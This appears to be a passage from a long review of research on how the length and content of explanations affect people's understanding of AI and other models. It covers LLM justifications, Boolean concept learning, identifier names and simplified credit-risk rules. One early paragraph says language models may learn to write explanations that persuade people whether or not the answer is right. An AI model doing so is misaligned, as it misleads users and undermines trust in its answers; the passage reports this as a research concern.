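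This may be because of how the models wrote the explanations. Each model first chose an answer and then justified it in reply to a separate request. A model can justify a wrong answer at length, so a longer justification need not contain more evidence that the answer is right. The researchers also varied whether an explanation began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of how confident the model was. People paid attention to these phrases, which probably lowered their scores at every length. A different group of participants, who saw the models' ordinary explanations, scored 0.59 to 0.60, still well below the 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities.

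When the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A few words that carried information about the model helped people's judgement more than a hundred words without it. This finding comes from a reanalysis of existing responses, not a new experiment. The matching phrases also didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions, because people rarely knew enough to replace a wrong answer with the right one.

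Steyvers and colleagues think people read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue to quality. They cite an earlier experiment in which people found longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative even though the content was the same. They also suggest that language models may learn to exploit this habit. Developers train the models on people's choices between responses, so if people tend to choose longer ones, training will favour explanations that convince people whether or not the answer is right.

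These results don't contradict the limit that Maehigashi and Yamada found. The median short explanation was under 50 words and the median long one was over 50, so this study mainly compared lengths on either side of the point where acceptance levelled off.

### Can a rating replace a test?

Ratings can be a reasonable substitute for response times when people have just used the explanation. In Lage and colleagues' experiments on decision sets, for example, ratings of difficulty mostly rose with response times. But participants who judged the mushroom rules or the credit explanations had not had to use them. The long mushroom rule may be more plausible, but anyone applying it has to check four features instead of one.

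Ratings can also reflect a different kind of difficulty from the one that matters in use. Piltaver and colleagues collected ratings of whole decision trees, and a designer who relied on those ratings would reduce the number of leaves, even if shorter paths would save readers more time on a single case.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants rated their understanding of an AI model after seeing explanations written by a language model. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long they took to finish the session (r = −0.08). This correlation compares fast people with slow people, whereas Lage and colleagues compared the same people's times on different rule sets. Someone who reads slowly may still understand well, so the weak correlation is little evidence about whether a harder explanation would get a worse rating.

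Ratings capture accuracy less well. In the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people reported slightly more confidence with the small visible pricing model but were worse at correcting its price for the three-bathroom apartment. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants estimated how well they would do on each subject, and those who expected to get more than half the questions right were not reliably better at judging the models' answers. Readers can notice that a task is slow or tedious, but someone who has misread a rule usually doesn't know it, so the mistake won't lower their rating.

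## Can a shorter description with the same content be harder to use?

Two explanations of different lengths can have the same content. The approval rule and the refusal rules, for example, give every loan applicant the same answer in 20 and 24 words. Lossless shortening, which keeps all of an explanation's content, can still slow readers down. Compact wording often leaves steps for the reader to carry out, and those steps can take longer than reading the text they replace.

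### A compact rule and an equivalent list

Suppose a model accepts some whole numbers and rejects the rest, and either of these statements describes it fully:

- Accept a number if its remainder on division by 23 is a nonzero square modulo 23.
- Accept a number if its remainder on division by 23 is 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 or 18.

A square modulo 23 is a remainder you can get by squaring a whole number and dividing by 23. For instance, 5 squared is 25, which leaves 2, so the model accepts 2. The compact rule has 16 words and the list has 23, counting each number as a word.

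The number 14 leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 23. A reader with the list checks its entries in order, reaches 16 without finding 14, and rejects the number after ten comparisons and no further arithmetic.

A reader with the compact rule has to find out whether any square leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 23. Squaring the numbers from 1 to 11 is enough, because the squares of 12 to 22 leave the same remainders in reverse order.

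| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 100 | 121 |
| Remainder | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 13 | 3 | 18 | 12 | 8 | 6 |

None of the remainders is 14, so the answer is again to reject. This took 11 squarings, 7 divisions (the first four squares are already below 23) and 11 comparisons, 29 steps in all. Most of these steps are also slower than glancing at the next number in a list.

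The gap widens with larger divisors. If the model divides by 1,009 instead of 23, the compact rule barely changes, but the list grows to 504 numbers. A reader can search that list in at most nine comparisons by repeatedly halving it, but may need 504 squarings to apply the compact rule. However, the list doesn't show the pattern, so a reader who has seen only the 11 numbers for 23 would struggle to say what the model would do with a different divisor.

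A reader who knows some number theory can use Euler's criterion, which involves raising the remainder to the 11th power and dividing by 23. This leaves 1 for a nonzero square and 22 for a number that isn't a square. For 14, it takes five multiplications and five divisions and leaves 22. A reader who doesn't know the criterion therefore needs about three times as many steps to use the same 16 words.

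### Description length and running time

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently worked out a general theory of how short a description can get. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

$$K_L(x) = \min\{\,|p| : L(p) = x\,\}$$

Here $x$ is the object, such as a string of digits, $|p|$ is the length of a program $p$, and $L(p)$ is what the program prints in the programming language $L$. A very short program can print a million zeros, but almost certainly not the results of a million coin flips, because they have no pattern and the program has to contain the results themselves.

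The shortest program depends on the language, but only up to a point. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose languages $A$ and $B$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every object $x$,

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c$$

One can prove this by writing an interpreter in $A$ that runs programs written in $B$. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest $B$ program for an object gives an $A$ program for the same object, longer only by the length of the interpreter. That length doesn't grow with the object, and the same argument works with $A$ and $B$ swapped.

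Theorists can usually ignore the constant because they study what happens as objects grow without limit, and an interpreter of 500 lines hardly matters next to a program of a million. It can matter much more to a person reading ten lines. With a constant of 500 lines, the theorem allows an object to take ten lines in one language and 510 in another, so it can't settle which of two short explanations is really shorter. For any object we choose, we could even invent a language that prints it with a one-letter command.

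A designer who gives a concept a name does something similar. A loan officer who knows the bank's policy needs only the two words "sound applicant", but a newcomer also needs the definition. The compact rule about squares has the same problem. The definition of a square modulo 23 given above takes 20 words, so a reader who needs it has to read 36 words in total, while the list takes 23.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. In the 1980s, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a separate measure for this, logical depth. In a simple version,

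$$\text{depth}_s(x) = \min\{\,T(p) : L(p) = x,\ |p| \le K_L(x) + s\,\}$$

where $T(p)$ is the running time of program $p$ and $s$ is an allowance for programs slightly longer than the shortest. An object is deep if every program close to the minimum length takes a long time to produce it. A table of the best move in every chess position is probably deep. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the whole table, but every known way of working it out would take far too long. The coin flips have a long description but are shallow, because the program only has to print them.

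The allowance $s$ corresponds to how much extra length the writer of an explanation will accept. With enough extra length, a program can contain the answers and print them. For the model that divides by 23, this takes seven more words and replaces all the squaring, but for 1,009 it takes about 500, which a writer might reasonably refuse to add. Neither list is deep for a computer, which finds all the squares almost instantly. A person is much slower and usually needs only one answer, so for readers the number of operations per input is more relevant than depth.

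### Concepts with short formulas are easier to learn

The best-known evidence that people are sensitive to description length comes from *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000). Feldman studied concepts defined by yes-or-no features and measured each concept's complexity as the number of literals in its shortest formula using only "and", "or" and "not". A literal is one mention of a feature, with or without "not". The formula "(A and B) or (A and not B)" has four literals but means the same as "A", so that concept has a complexity of 1. "(A and B) or (not A and not B)" has no shorter equivalent, so its complexity is 4.

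The 215 participants learned to recognise species of imaginary amoebas that differed in three or four features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. For each species, they saw all the members on one side of a screen and all the non-members on the other for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified every amoeba from memory. The study covered 41 logically distinct types of concept, far more than earlier experiments.

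Accuracy fell steadily as the shortest formula got longer. People also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the examples of the species. Together, formula length and labelling explained about half of the variation in accuracy. The labelling effect suggests that the bank's approved applicants would be easier to learn than its refused ones, even though both formulas have three literals, because only one of the eight combinations of income, debt and past default leads to approval.

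Feldman also thought he had explained a 1961 result by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins, who compared six types of concept, each with three features and four members. Listing the four members in full takes 12 literals for every type, but some types compress much better than others. The table shows how hard people found each type, Feldman's formula lengths, and the corrected lengths from *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, 2013).

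| Type | Difficulty for people | Feldman's length | Corrected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Easiest | 1 | 1 |
| II | Harder than I | 4 | 4 |
| III | Harder than II | 6 | 4 |
| IV | About the same as III | 6 | 5 |
| V | About the same as III | 6 | 6 |
| VI | Hardest | 10 | 10 |

The original lengths match the order of difficulty perfectly. But finding the shortest formula is computationally hard, and Feldman had used approximate methods. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, used a more systematic procedure, found simpler formulas for some types, and showed that the corrected lengths don't predict the right order. Type III now has the same length as type II, although people find type III harder.

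The predictions also depend on the language the formulas are written in. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that the predictions get much worse if the formulas can also use "or else", meaning one or the other but not both. Type VI, which people find hardest, consists of the amoebas that have an even number of the three features. With "or else", its formula needs only three literals instead of ten, while Type III, which is moderately hard, still needs four. Formula length would then wrongly predict that Type VI is easier than Type III.

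People's own descriptions don't look much like minimal formulas either. In an experiment that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird review, participants worked out how three switches controlled a light, and only 2% of their descriptions were minimal formulas. Many used ideas that the formulas lack, such as two switches being "in the same position". One description, that the light comes on when the switches are all on or all off, made an apparently difficult concept easy.

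Goodwin and Johnson-Laird favour their own theory, which counts the separate possibilities a person has to keep in mind after dropping irrelevant features. It explains 57% of the variation in Feldman's data, modestly more than formula length does. It doesn't fix the problem with types II and III, since both have a count of two.

Even with its original figures, Feldman's study wouldn't show that a short explanation is easier to use than a longer one with the same content. His measure depends only on the concept, so equivalent explanations, such as the compact rule and the list, get the same score. His participants also never read a rule. They saw examples and had to find their own way to remember them, and a concept with a short formula probably leaves less to remember. The study supports formula length as a rough predictor of how hard some content is to learn, but formula length can't help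 a designer choose the wording once the content is fixed.

Applying a compressed rule also takes time. *Response times seen as decompression times in Boolean concept use* (Bradmetz and Mathy, 2008) reports three experiments in which undergraduates learned concepts with two or three features and were timed as they classified examples. The times fitted a model in which people unpack a stored rule one piece of information at a time. In that model, the time to compress examples into a rule is closely linked to the time to unpack it. This may be true of such small concepts, but it doesn't have to be true of others. The rule about squares, for example, takes much longer to apply than to read and remember.

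### Rules that a machine has learned

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes more fully the family-relations experiment by Schmid and colleagues, in which a helper concept equivalent to "parent" did little to improve students' answers. It defines a program's textual complexity as the number of occurrences of relation names, function names and variables in the program. The sizes below come from applying this definition to the programs printed in the paper. The scores are averages over the versions with and without the helper, calculated from the published group means.

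| Program | Size without helper | Size with helper | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 4.2 |

The helper removed three-quarters of the great-grandparent program without changing its meaning, but the only sign of a benefit was the weak one already described. The ancestor program had the lowest scores by far, although it was less than a third as long as the full great-grandparent program.

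The ancestor program is probably difficult because it is recursive, meaning that the definition uses itself. X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y. To check whether Jake is an ancestor of Sam, a reader finds that Jake is John's father and then has to check whether John is an ancestor of Sam. John is Harry's father, so the reader checks Harry next and finds that he is Sam's father. The reader applies the same few lines three times while remembering what led to each check, and may also try branches that lead nowhere, such as Jake's daughter Alice.

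This isn't a clean test of lossless shortening, because "ancestor" is a different concept from "great-grandparent". Every student also got "ancestor" last, so fatigue may have lowered the scores, though practice should have raised them. A fairer test would measure whether students answer faster when "ancestor" is defined without recursion. The family tree had only four generations, so separate rules for parents, grandparents and great-grandparents would cover every case, and the program would have a size of 144 instead of 30.

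In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that people can often apply a rule they couldn't have discovered. The rule had the same logical form as "grandparent" but described an invented type of chemical reaction. Of 22 students who saw labelled examples, 13 tried to write down the rule and one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 when classifying new cases. After they read the rule a computer had learned from the examples, their average rose to 5.24. A separate group that saw the rule from the start averaged 4.33.

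Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing on those alone would earn 2.5 points on average. The students who had seen only examples probably left questions unanswered, and part of the improvement may have come from their being more willing to answer. Still, most of them clearly learned something from the rule. It was hard to find but fairly easy to apply, unlike the rule about squares, which is easy to state but takes a lot of work to apply.

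The result met a standard that the AI researcher Donald Michie had set in 1988. He called a learning system "ultra-strong" if it could teach people what it had learned, so that they did better than they would by studying the data themselves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still credits the experiment as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, and argues that such learning should be a central goal for AI systems that do science.

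### The cognitive window

A learned rule can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measured the effect of an explanation by subtracting people's accuracy after studying examples alone from their accuracy after studying examples with the explanation. They proposed that an explanation helps only inside a "cognitive window" with two limits:

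- **Learning the rule.** The explanation does harm if the number of possible rules of that size exceeds what the reader can search through.
- **Applying the rule.** The explanation gives no benefit if running it costs at least as much as solving the problem from the basic facts.

The limit on learning is

$$B = m^n\, p^{(1+j)n}$$

where $n$ is the number of clauses (single rules) that everyone in a group can comprehend, $p$ is the number of basic concepts, $m$ is the number of templates for building clauses, and $j$ is the largest number of conditions in a template. In their game experiment, $m$ was 4 and both $p$ and $j$ were 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible programs by 32. There are about a thousand with two clauses, a million with four and 34 billion with seven. For the cost of applying a rule, Ai and colleagues add up the symbols in every expression that a computer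 evaluates while running the program on a given input. It therefore measures work on one case, like an operation count.

Their main example is Noughts and Crosses (tic-tac-toe). Here are two ways to describe a move that guarantees a win on the player's next turn:

- Make a move after which your opponent can't win at once and can't stop you from winning on your next turn.
- Make a move that gives you two pairs and your opponent none.

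A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose remaining square is empty. A player who uses pairs only has to inspect the lines on the board, instead of imagining each reply and looking for a win after it. Pairs have to be explained, so the total description isn't necessarily shorter, but they make the strategy easier to carry out. The researchers gave their learning program this concept in advance, and the program used it to build its rules.

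Explanations had no consistent effect in three trials with ordinary Noughts and Crosses, perhaps because many adults already played well. The researchers then disguised the game as the Island Game, which has the same underlying structure, but players win by taking three territories on one island or three with the same resource. All participants learned what a pair was and practised on nine examples with the right answers. Half also received explanations in words and pictures, based on the learned rules. The main comparison was between two groups of 29 people from Mechanical Turk whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low.

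People with explanations did better than those without on wins in two moves (p = 0.028), but the explanations made people worse at wins in three moves (p = 0.005) and had no significant effect on immediate wins.

Ai and colleagues argue that the cognitive window accounts for all three results. The two-move rule is short and takes much less work to apply than searching through replies. The rule for immediate wins takes no less work than looking for the winning move directly. The three-move rule takes less work than a search, but it expands to seven clauses, which was apparently too many to learn. Nobody in the experiment could describe that strategy well afterwards. The researchers suspect that people learned only part of the rule, which can be worse than not having it.

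However, they based their estimates of how many clauses people can comprehend on what participants in these same experiments managed to write. The estimates were two clauses for the Mechanical Turk group and four for a group of students. Setting the limit after seeing the answers makes it easier for the theory to fit them. The student group was also too small to confirm either effect, since only seven students received explanations and two did not. The harm from the three-move rule is still a reason to be wary of long explanations, but the exact limit is uncertain.

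If a short description is hard to use because the reader must learn too much at once, teaching the parts separately might help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, found that people understood some tasks better when they learned them in one order rather than the reverse. In some cases, explanations for an earlier task also helped people with a later one. A compact rule may therefore be usable only after the reader has learned the concepts in it.

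### Short names in program code

Software developers can shorten code without losing content by replacing a descriptive variable name with an abbreviation or a letter. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017), in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, tested the effect of this on 72 professional developers. Each looked for defects in six short functions whose variables were named with full words, three-letter abbreviations or single letters. Comments at the top gave the meaning of every short name, so all three versions contained the same information.

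One function was supposed to join two lists, but it put items from the second list in the wrong positions. When the variable names were full words, the faulty line stored "second" at position "index + 1" of "result", when it should have used "index + length". With single-letter names, which would not change how the code runs, the same line stored "h" at position "f + 1" of "e".

Developers found defects about 19% faster when variable names were full words (0.78 per minute) than when they were abbreviations (0.65) or letters (0.66). Abbreviations and letters did not differ significantly. With the shorter names, developers spent more time on the comments, presumably to look up what the names meant. The type of name made no significant difference when they only had to find a syntax error, such as a missing semicolon, which they could do without knowing what the variables stood for.

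The experiment probably made decoding harder than it is in normal work. Participants could see only seven lines at a time and had to scroll back to the comments, while an ordinary editor would show the whole function. The variables were also lettered in order of appearance, so the loop counter in the example was "f" instead of the usual "i", which many programmers would recognise at once.

Single-letter variable names may do less harm when the letters are familiar. *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) summarises research in which changing variable names made no significant difference to people's ability to modify code. A survey in the same research found that programmers strongly associate certain letters with particular types and meanings, so such a letter can work like a word the reader already knows.

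Longer names can also help readers work faster because they contain more information. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers found defects about 14% faster with longer, more descriptive names. This supports adding useful content, whereas Hofmeister and colleagues kept the content equal and changed only how readers got to it.

### When a short form saves time

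Whether lossless shortening helps depends on what the reader already knows, how often they will use the short form, and how much work it takes to decode. Suppose a reader needs $\ell$ seconds to learn a short form, $d$ seconds to decode and apply it each time, and $w$ seconds to apply the longer version. Over $n$ uses, the short form saves time if $\ell + nd < nw$. When $d$ is smaller than $w$, this means

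$$n > \frac{\ell}{w - d}$$

In a made-up example, a new loan officer takes 40 seconds to learn what "sound applicant" means. Rules containing the name then take six seconds to apply, compared with eight when the conditions are written out, so the name starts to save time after 20 cases. An officer who handles 30 applications a day benefits on the first day, but an auditor who checks only five cases doesn't. Someone who already knows the term benefits immediately. If the officer has to look up the definition every time, and each case then takes 12 seconds, the name never saves time. This may explain why readers in the experiments by Lage and colleagues, who met each name only a few times, were slower with named chunks.

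Even a reader who understands a compact rule may find it slow to apply. A mathematician who knows all about squares modulo 23 can still check whether 14 is one of them faster with a list. However, anyone who expects many such questions can work out the 11 squares once and keep the list. A writer can also provide the list, along with the compact rule for readers who want to know where the numbers come from.

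## What is lost when an explanation is shortened by leaving things out?

Most models are too large to shorten enough by rewording alone, so a writer who wants a short explanation has to leave out some of the content (lossy shortening).

Suppose the bank tells applicants its refusal rules for low income and high debt, but leaves out the one for past defaults. Both rules are true, but they don't cover the whole policy. If the bank also keeps the last line, "Otherwise approve", the explanation becomes false, because it implies that someone with a good income, little debt and a past default will be approved. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, call the first problem a lack of completeness and the second a lack of soundness. Completeness is how much of the system an explanation describes, and soundness is how truthful each part of it is.

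### Partial and simplified accounts of a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues varied the two properties in explanations of a system that recommended songs. Each participant named five artists. The system found the 15 people with the most similar tastes, out of about 200,000 listeners on the music site Last.fm, and picked 20 artists they listened to. Then 100 decision trees voted on which of those artists' songs the participant would like, using features such as tempo and loudness.

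The researchers gave 17 people, none with a background in computer science, one of four sets of explanations on paper:

| | High soundness, high completeness | Medium on both | High soundness, low completeness | Low soundness, high completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for choosing the song | 4 of the 100 trees | One tree that approximates the 100 | 4 of the 100 trees | A tree with a single feature |
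| Similar listeners shown | 15 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| System's certainty | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overview of the whole process | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Everyone also got a full list of the features the system could use. Participants heard up to eight recommended songs, said after each one why they thought the system had chosen it, and answered more questions at the end. The researchers scored each person's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the system worked, by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. For example, it was correct to say that a combination of features led to the choice, and incorrect to name a feature the system didn't use, such as the singer's tone of voice.

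People with the fullest explanations got three of the four highest scores, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium version to be the best compromise and the fullest explanations to overload people, as eight visible weights seemed to do with the apartment pricing model. The group whose explanations had low soundness and high completeness had the second-highest average, while the group whose explanations had high soundness and low completeness had some of the worst scores.

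Completeness probably mattered because some of the system's behaviour made sense only to people who knew about both stages. Someone who sees four trees about loudness and tempo learns why one song ranked above another, but not why the system was considering that artist. As explanations became more complete, more people understood how the system chose artists. People in the two high-completeness groups also named more features that the system really used (5.5 on average, against 4.3) and fewer that it didn't (4.6 against 6.3), even though every group had the same feature list. But more content didn't always help, since only two participants ever mentioned the certainty figures.

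The evidence is weak because the study was qualitative, each group had four or five people, and the researchers reported no statistical tests of the differences in score. Scores also included credit for describing how the system chose artists, but only two groups received the overview that explained this.

Kulesza and colleagues also suggest that detailed trees drew attention away from the other sheets, because people in the high-soundness groups looked at the overview an average of 0.8 times, compared with 1.4 in the low-soundness group. But half of the high-soundness participants didn't have the overview. If the average includes them, those who had it looked at it about 1.6 times each, and the difference disappears.

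If readers won't put up with a full explanation, the researchers advise designers to reduce soundness and keep completeness. The group with low soundness and high completeness thought their explanations were the most worth the effort, but trusted them least. One person in that group couldn't understand why the system kept "going back to" loudness. A false reason for a song recommendation does little harm, but a false reason for refusing a loan may lead the applicant to spend a year fixing the wrong thing.

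### From 42 features to seven

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured more precisely what each omission costs. They started with models that consist of a single equation and removed one kind of information at a time. The equation is

$$z(x) = \alpha \prod_{j=1}^{m} x_j^{\beta_j}$$

where $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, rescaled to be positive, $\beta_j$ is its exponent, $\alpha$ is a constant and $m$ is the number of features. A higher $z$ means a higher estimated risk. When $\alpha$ is positive, features with positive exponents raise the risk and features with negative exponents lower it. The equation for loan defaults had 42 features, including the interest received so far and the time since the last payment. Nothing in it is hidden, but few people would read it.

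The researchers derived four shorter forms:

- **The pruned equation** keeps only the features with the largest exponents, ignoring sign. In the loan example, seven remain.
- **The directional rule** keeps the same features but replaces each exponent with 1 or −1.
- **The scorecard** turns each feature into a yes-or-no condition, such as "income is high", and gives each condition one to five points.
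- **The tally** uses the same conditions but counts each as one point.

They illustrate these forms with a pruned equation for credit-card default:

$$z = c \cdot \text{utilization}^{1.4} \cdot \text{months employed}^{-0.9} \cdot \text{age}^{-0.4}$$

Utilization is the share of a credit limit in use, and $c$ is a positive constant. In this equation, doubling utilization multiplies the score by 2.6, halving the months employed multiplies it by 1.9, and halving the age multiplies it by 1.3. In the directional rule, each of these changes multiplies the score by 2, which can reverse the order of two people. For example, if one person has twice a typical customer's utilization and another has half the typical months employed and half the typical age, the equation ranks the first as slightly riskier (2.6 times the typical score against 2.5), while the directional rule ranks the second as much riskier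 (4 times against 2).

The researchers' applicant has high utilization and a short time in work, but isn't young. On the scorecard, high utilization is worth 5 points, a short time in work 3, and being young 1, so the applicant gets 8 points, above the threshold of 6. The applicant also meets two conditions, which is the tally's threshold, so both forms flag the applicant as risky. Neither form records how high the utilization is, so someone barely over the cut-off gets the same 5 points on the scorecard as someone far above it. The tally also leaves out how much each condition matters. It would flag a young applicant with a short time in work and low utilization, who would get only 4 points on the scorecard and pass.

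### Performance and fidelity

The researchers tested all the forms on four financial datasets. They measured predictive performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a model ranks every actual defaulter or fraudster above everyone else. A random ranking scores about the share of defaulters or fraudsters in the data. They measured fidelity, which is how closely a simplified model's outputs agree with the original's, with Kendall's tau between the two models' scores. Tau is 1 if both models rank everyone in the same order. Each cell below gives performance first and fidelity second.

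| Data | Random ranking | Full equation | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 / 1 | 0.885 / 0.85 | 0.642 / 0.57 | 0.329 / 0.21 | 0.300 / 0.20 |
| Account fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 / 1 | 0.647 / 0.85 | 0.639 / 0.83 | 0.333 / 0.67 | 0.291 / 0.66 |
| Credit default | 0.221 | 0.380 / 1 | 0.377 / 0.82 | 0.381 / 0.74 | 0.303 / 0.38 | 0.334 / 0.53 |
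| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 / 1 | 0.675 / 0.70 | 0.621 / 0.61 | 0.018 / 0.26 | 0.017 / 0.41 |

Pruning barely reduced performance, with a largest loss of 0.003. Lumadjeng and colleagues give the largest loss as 0.008, on account fraud, but their table shows that this figure is for the directional rule. The loss from pruning is small partly because the researchers kept removing features only while performance on a separate set of cases stayed within 0.01 of the full equation. It is more surprising that seven of 42 features were enough.

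Replacing values with yes-or-no conditions lost far more. The researchers set each cut-off at the median to isolate the effect of discarding the exact values, so a scorecard with well-chosen cut-offs could do better.

A shorter rule can perform well with low fidelity because performance compares its ranking with what actually happened, while fidelity compares it with the full equation's ranking. Suppose four people have loans, and only Ann defaults. The full equation ranks them Ann, Ben, Carla, Dev, from most to least risky, and a shorter rule ranks them Ann, Dev, Carla, Ben. Both put Ann first, so both have perfect performance. But of the six possible pairs, the two rankings agree on the three that include Ann and disagree on the other three, so Kendall's tau is 0. In the loan data, about 90% of borrowers didn't default, and a shorter rule can reorder them in many ways without affecting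 performance. It can also make different mistakes from the full equation and be right just as often. The directional rule did this for credit default, where it matched the equation's performance with a fidelity of 0.74.

Which loss matters depends on the reader's purpose. A lender who wants a simple rule for making new decisions needs one that performs well. A borrower who wants to know how the existing model treated them needs a rule with high fidelity to that model, though even a rule that matches the model's outputs can reach them for different reasons.

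Good average results can also hide large changes for individuals. Lumadjeng and colleagues show that pruning can change the logarithm of a person's score by at most $L$ times the sum of the absolute values of the removed exponents. With their feature scaling, $L$ is about 4.6, so if that sum is 0.1, an unusual borrower's score could rise or fall by a factor of up to 1.6.

The researchers also found a way to estimate the fidelity of a directional rule before anyone builds it. They calculate the correlation between the logarithms of the two scores:

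$$\rho = \frac{\text{cov}(F, D)}{\text{sd}(F)\,\text{sd}(D)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho)$$

Here $F$ is the logarithm of the full equation's score, leaving out the constant, so it equals the sum of $\beta_j \log x_j$ over all the features. $D$ is the same sum with each exponent replaced by its sign, or by 0 for a removed feature. The covariance, cov, measures how $F$ and $D$ vary together across people, sd is the standard deviation, and $\tau$ is the predicted fidelity. If the three features in the credit-card example were uncorrelated and varied equally, $\rho$ would be 0.91 and $\tau$ would be 0.73. If the exponents were instead 1.4, −0.1 and −0.1, $\tau$ would be only 0.46, because the rule would give two nearly irrelevant features the same weight as the main one. The average prediction error was 0.017 for three of the datasets. The error was much larger for account fraud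 (0.236), where many people had identical scores and the formula's assumptions failed.

### A comprehension test that missed the losses

Lumadjeng and colleagues also showed 36 people the four shorter forms, for loan default and account fraud, and asked how a stated condition, such as a high value of some feature, affected the prediction. Between 92% and 100% of answers were correct for every form, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. The questions were about the direction of each effect, which all four forms keep. Readers would have needed the information that the forms discard to tell which of two borrowers had the higher risk under the original model. Nobody saw the 42-feature equation, so the study also doesn't show how much pruning helped readers.

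Participants rated the directional rule, scorecard and tally as easier to understand than the pruned equation. When asked which form they would use in practice, the 14 people in finance or risk chose the directional rule in 57% of cases and one of the two point-based forms in 29%. The 20 researchers in AI and machine learning chose the directional rule in 18% of cases and a point-based form in 72%. The groups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large. Participants did not see how well each form predicted, so the AI researchers did not know that the forms they mostly chose performed worst.

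The directional rule was easy to read and usually kept much of the equation's performance, but these findings come from two different versions of the rule. People read a sentence that began "Predict default when total interest received is high, total payment is low". The researchers tested a formula that multiplies and divides exact values. The sentence contains no values and no way to combine them. A reader applying it would probably count how many of the conditions hold, as in the tally, which scored 0.300 on the loan data, compared with the formula's 0.642.

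### One value or a range of values

An explanation can also lose information by giving a single value when a range of values would be true. For example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant who owes $12,000 that it would have approved the loan if they had owed $9,000, which is a point counterfactual. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as a debt between $8,000 and $9,900.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in an online experiment. Its 236 participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from an AI model. One group saw only the model's predictions. The others also saw either feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at 50,000 less.

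In the first 20 trials, participants saw the model's prediction and estimated the true price themselves. Participants shown intervals were closer to the true price than those shown no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations (p < 0.05). Participants shown points were closer by 0.12, which was not significant (p = 0.079). Röber and colleagues write that the results clearly show the superiority of intervals over the other explanations, but they found no significant difference between the types of explanation. The results for intervals and points are nearly the same, although the first just passes the significance threshold and the second just misses it.

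The researchers call this outcome "model understanding", but it isn't simulatability, which the next 20 trials tested by asking participants to predict the AI's predictions for new houses. None of the explanations made a significant difference in those trials. People with intervals may simply have stayed closer to the model's prediction, which was usually better than their own. In the last part of the experiment, people with intervals left the decision to the AI more often than people with no explanation did (p < 0.01), but only when they had all the information about the house.

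The interval is longer than the point because it gives two numbers for each feature instead of one, and more informative because it tells the reader that the values in between work too. The experiment changed length and information together, so it can't show which one mattered. A comparison with two separate point counterfactuals would help, because they contain as many numbers as one interval but don't cover the values between them. The extra numbers did not slow readers much. The interval group took 1,485 seconds on average to complete the study and the point group took 1,503, and completion times did not differ significantly between the four groups.

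### How much the reader already knows

The same omission can harm one reader and help another. McNamara and colleagues (1996), in *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, ran two experiments on this with school science texts that left some connections for the reader to work out. The participants were between the 6th and 10th grades, according to *How to Use This Blog* (2011), an annotated bibliography by students at Minnesota State University.

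In the first experiment, 36 students read one of three versions of a biology passage. The original had 590 words, a revision with clearer subtopics had 821, and an expanded version that also explained the links between concepts had 1,167. Students who read the revision answered questions better than those who read the original. The longest version sometimes led to worse comprehension than the revision, perhaps because weaker readers struggled with the extra length.

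In the second experiment, 56 students read one of four versions of a text about heart disease. The researchers filled gaps by replacing pronouns with nouns, adding words that connect sentences, and linking unfamiliar ideas to familiar ones. According to BYU's *how less clarity could improve active processing* (2022), all students remembered more from the text with fewer gaps. But on questions that required them to connect ideas or solve a new problem, students who knew little about the subject did better with fewer gaps, while those who knew more did better with more gaps. McNamara and colleagues concluded that gaps help learning "provided the learner has an appropriate knowledge background". They reasoned that knowledgeable readers fill a gap from memory, which connects the text to what they already know, while beginners lack the knowledge to fill it.

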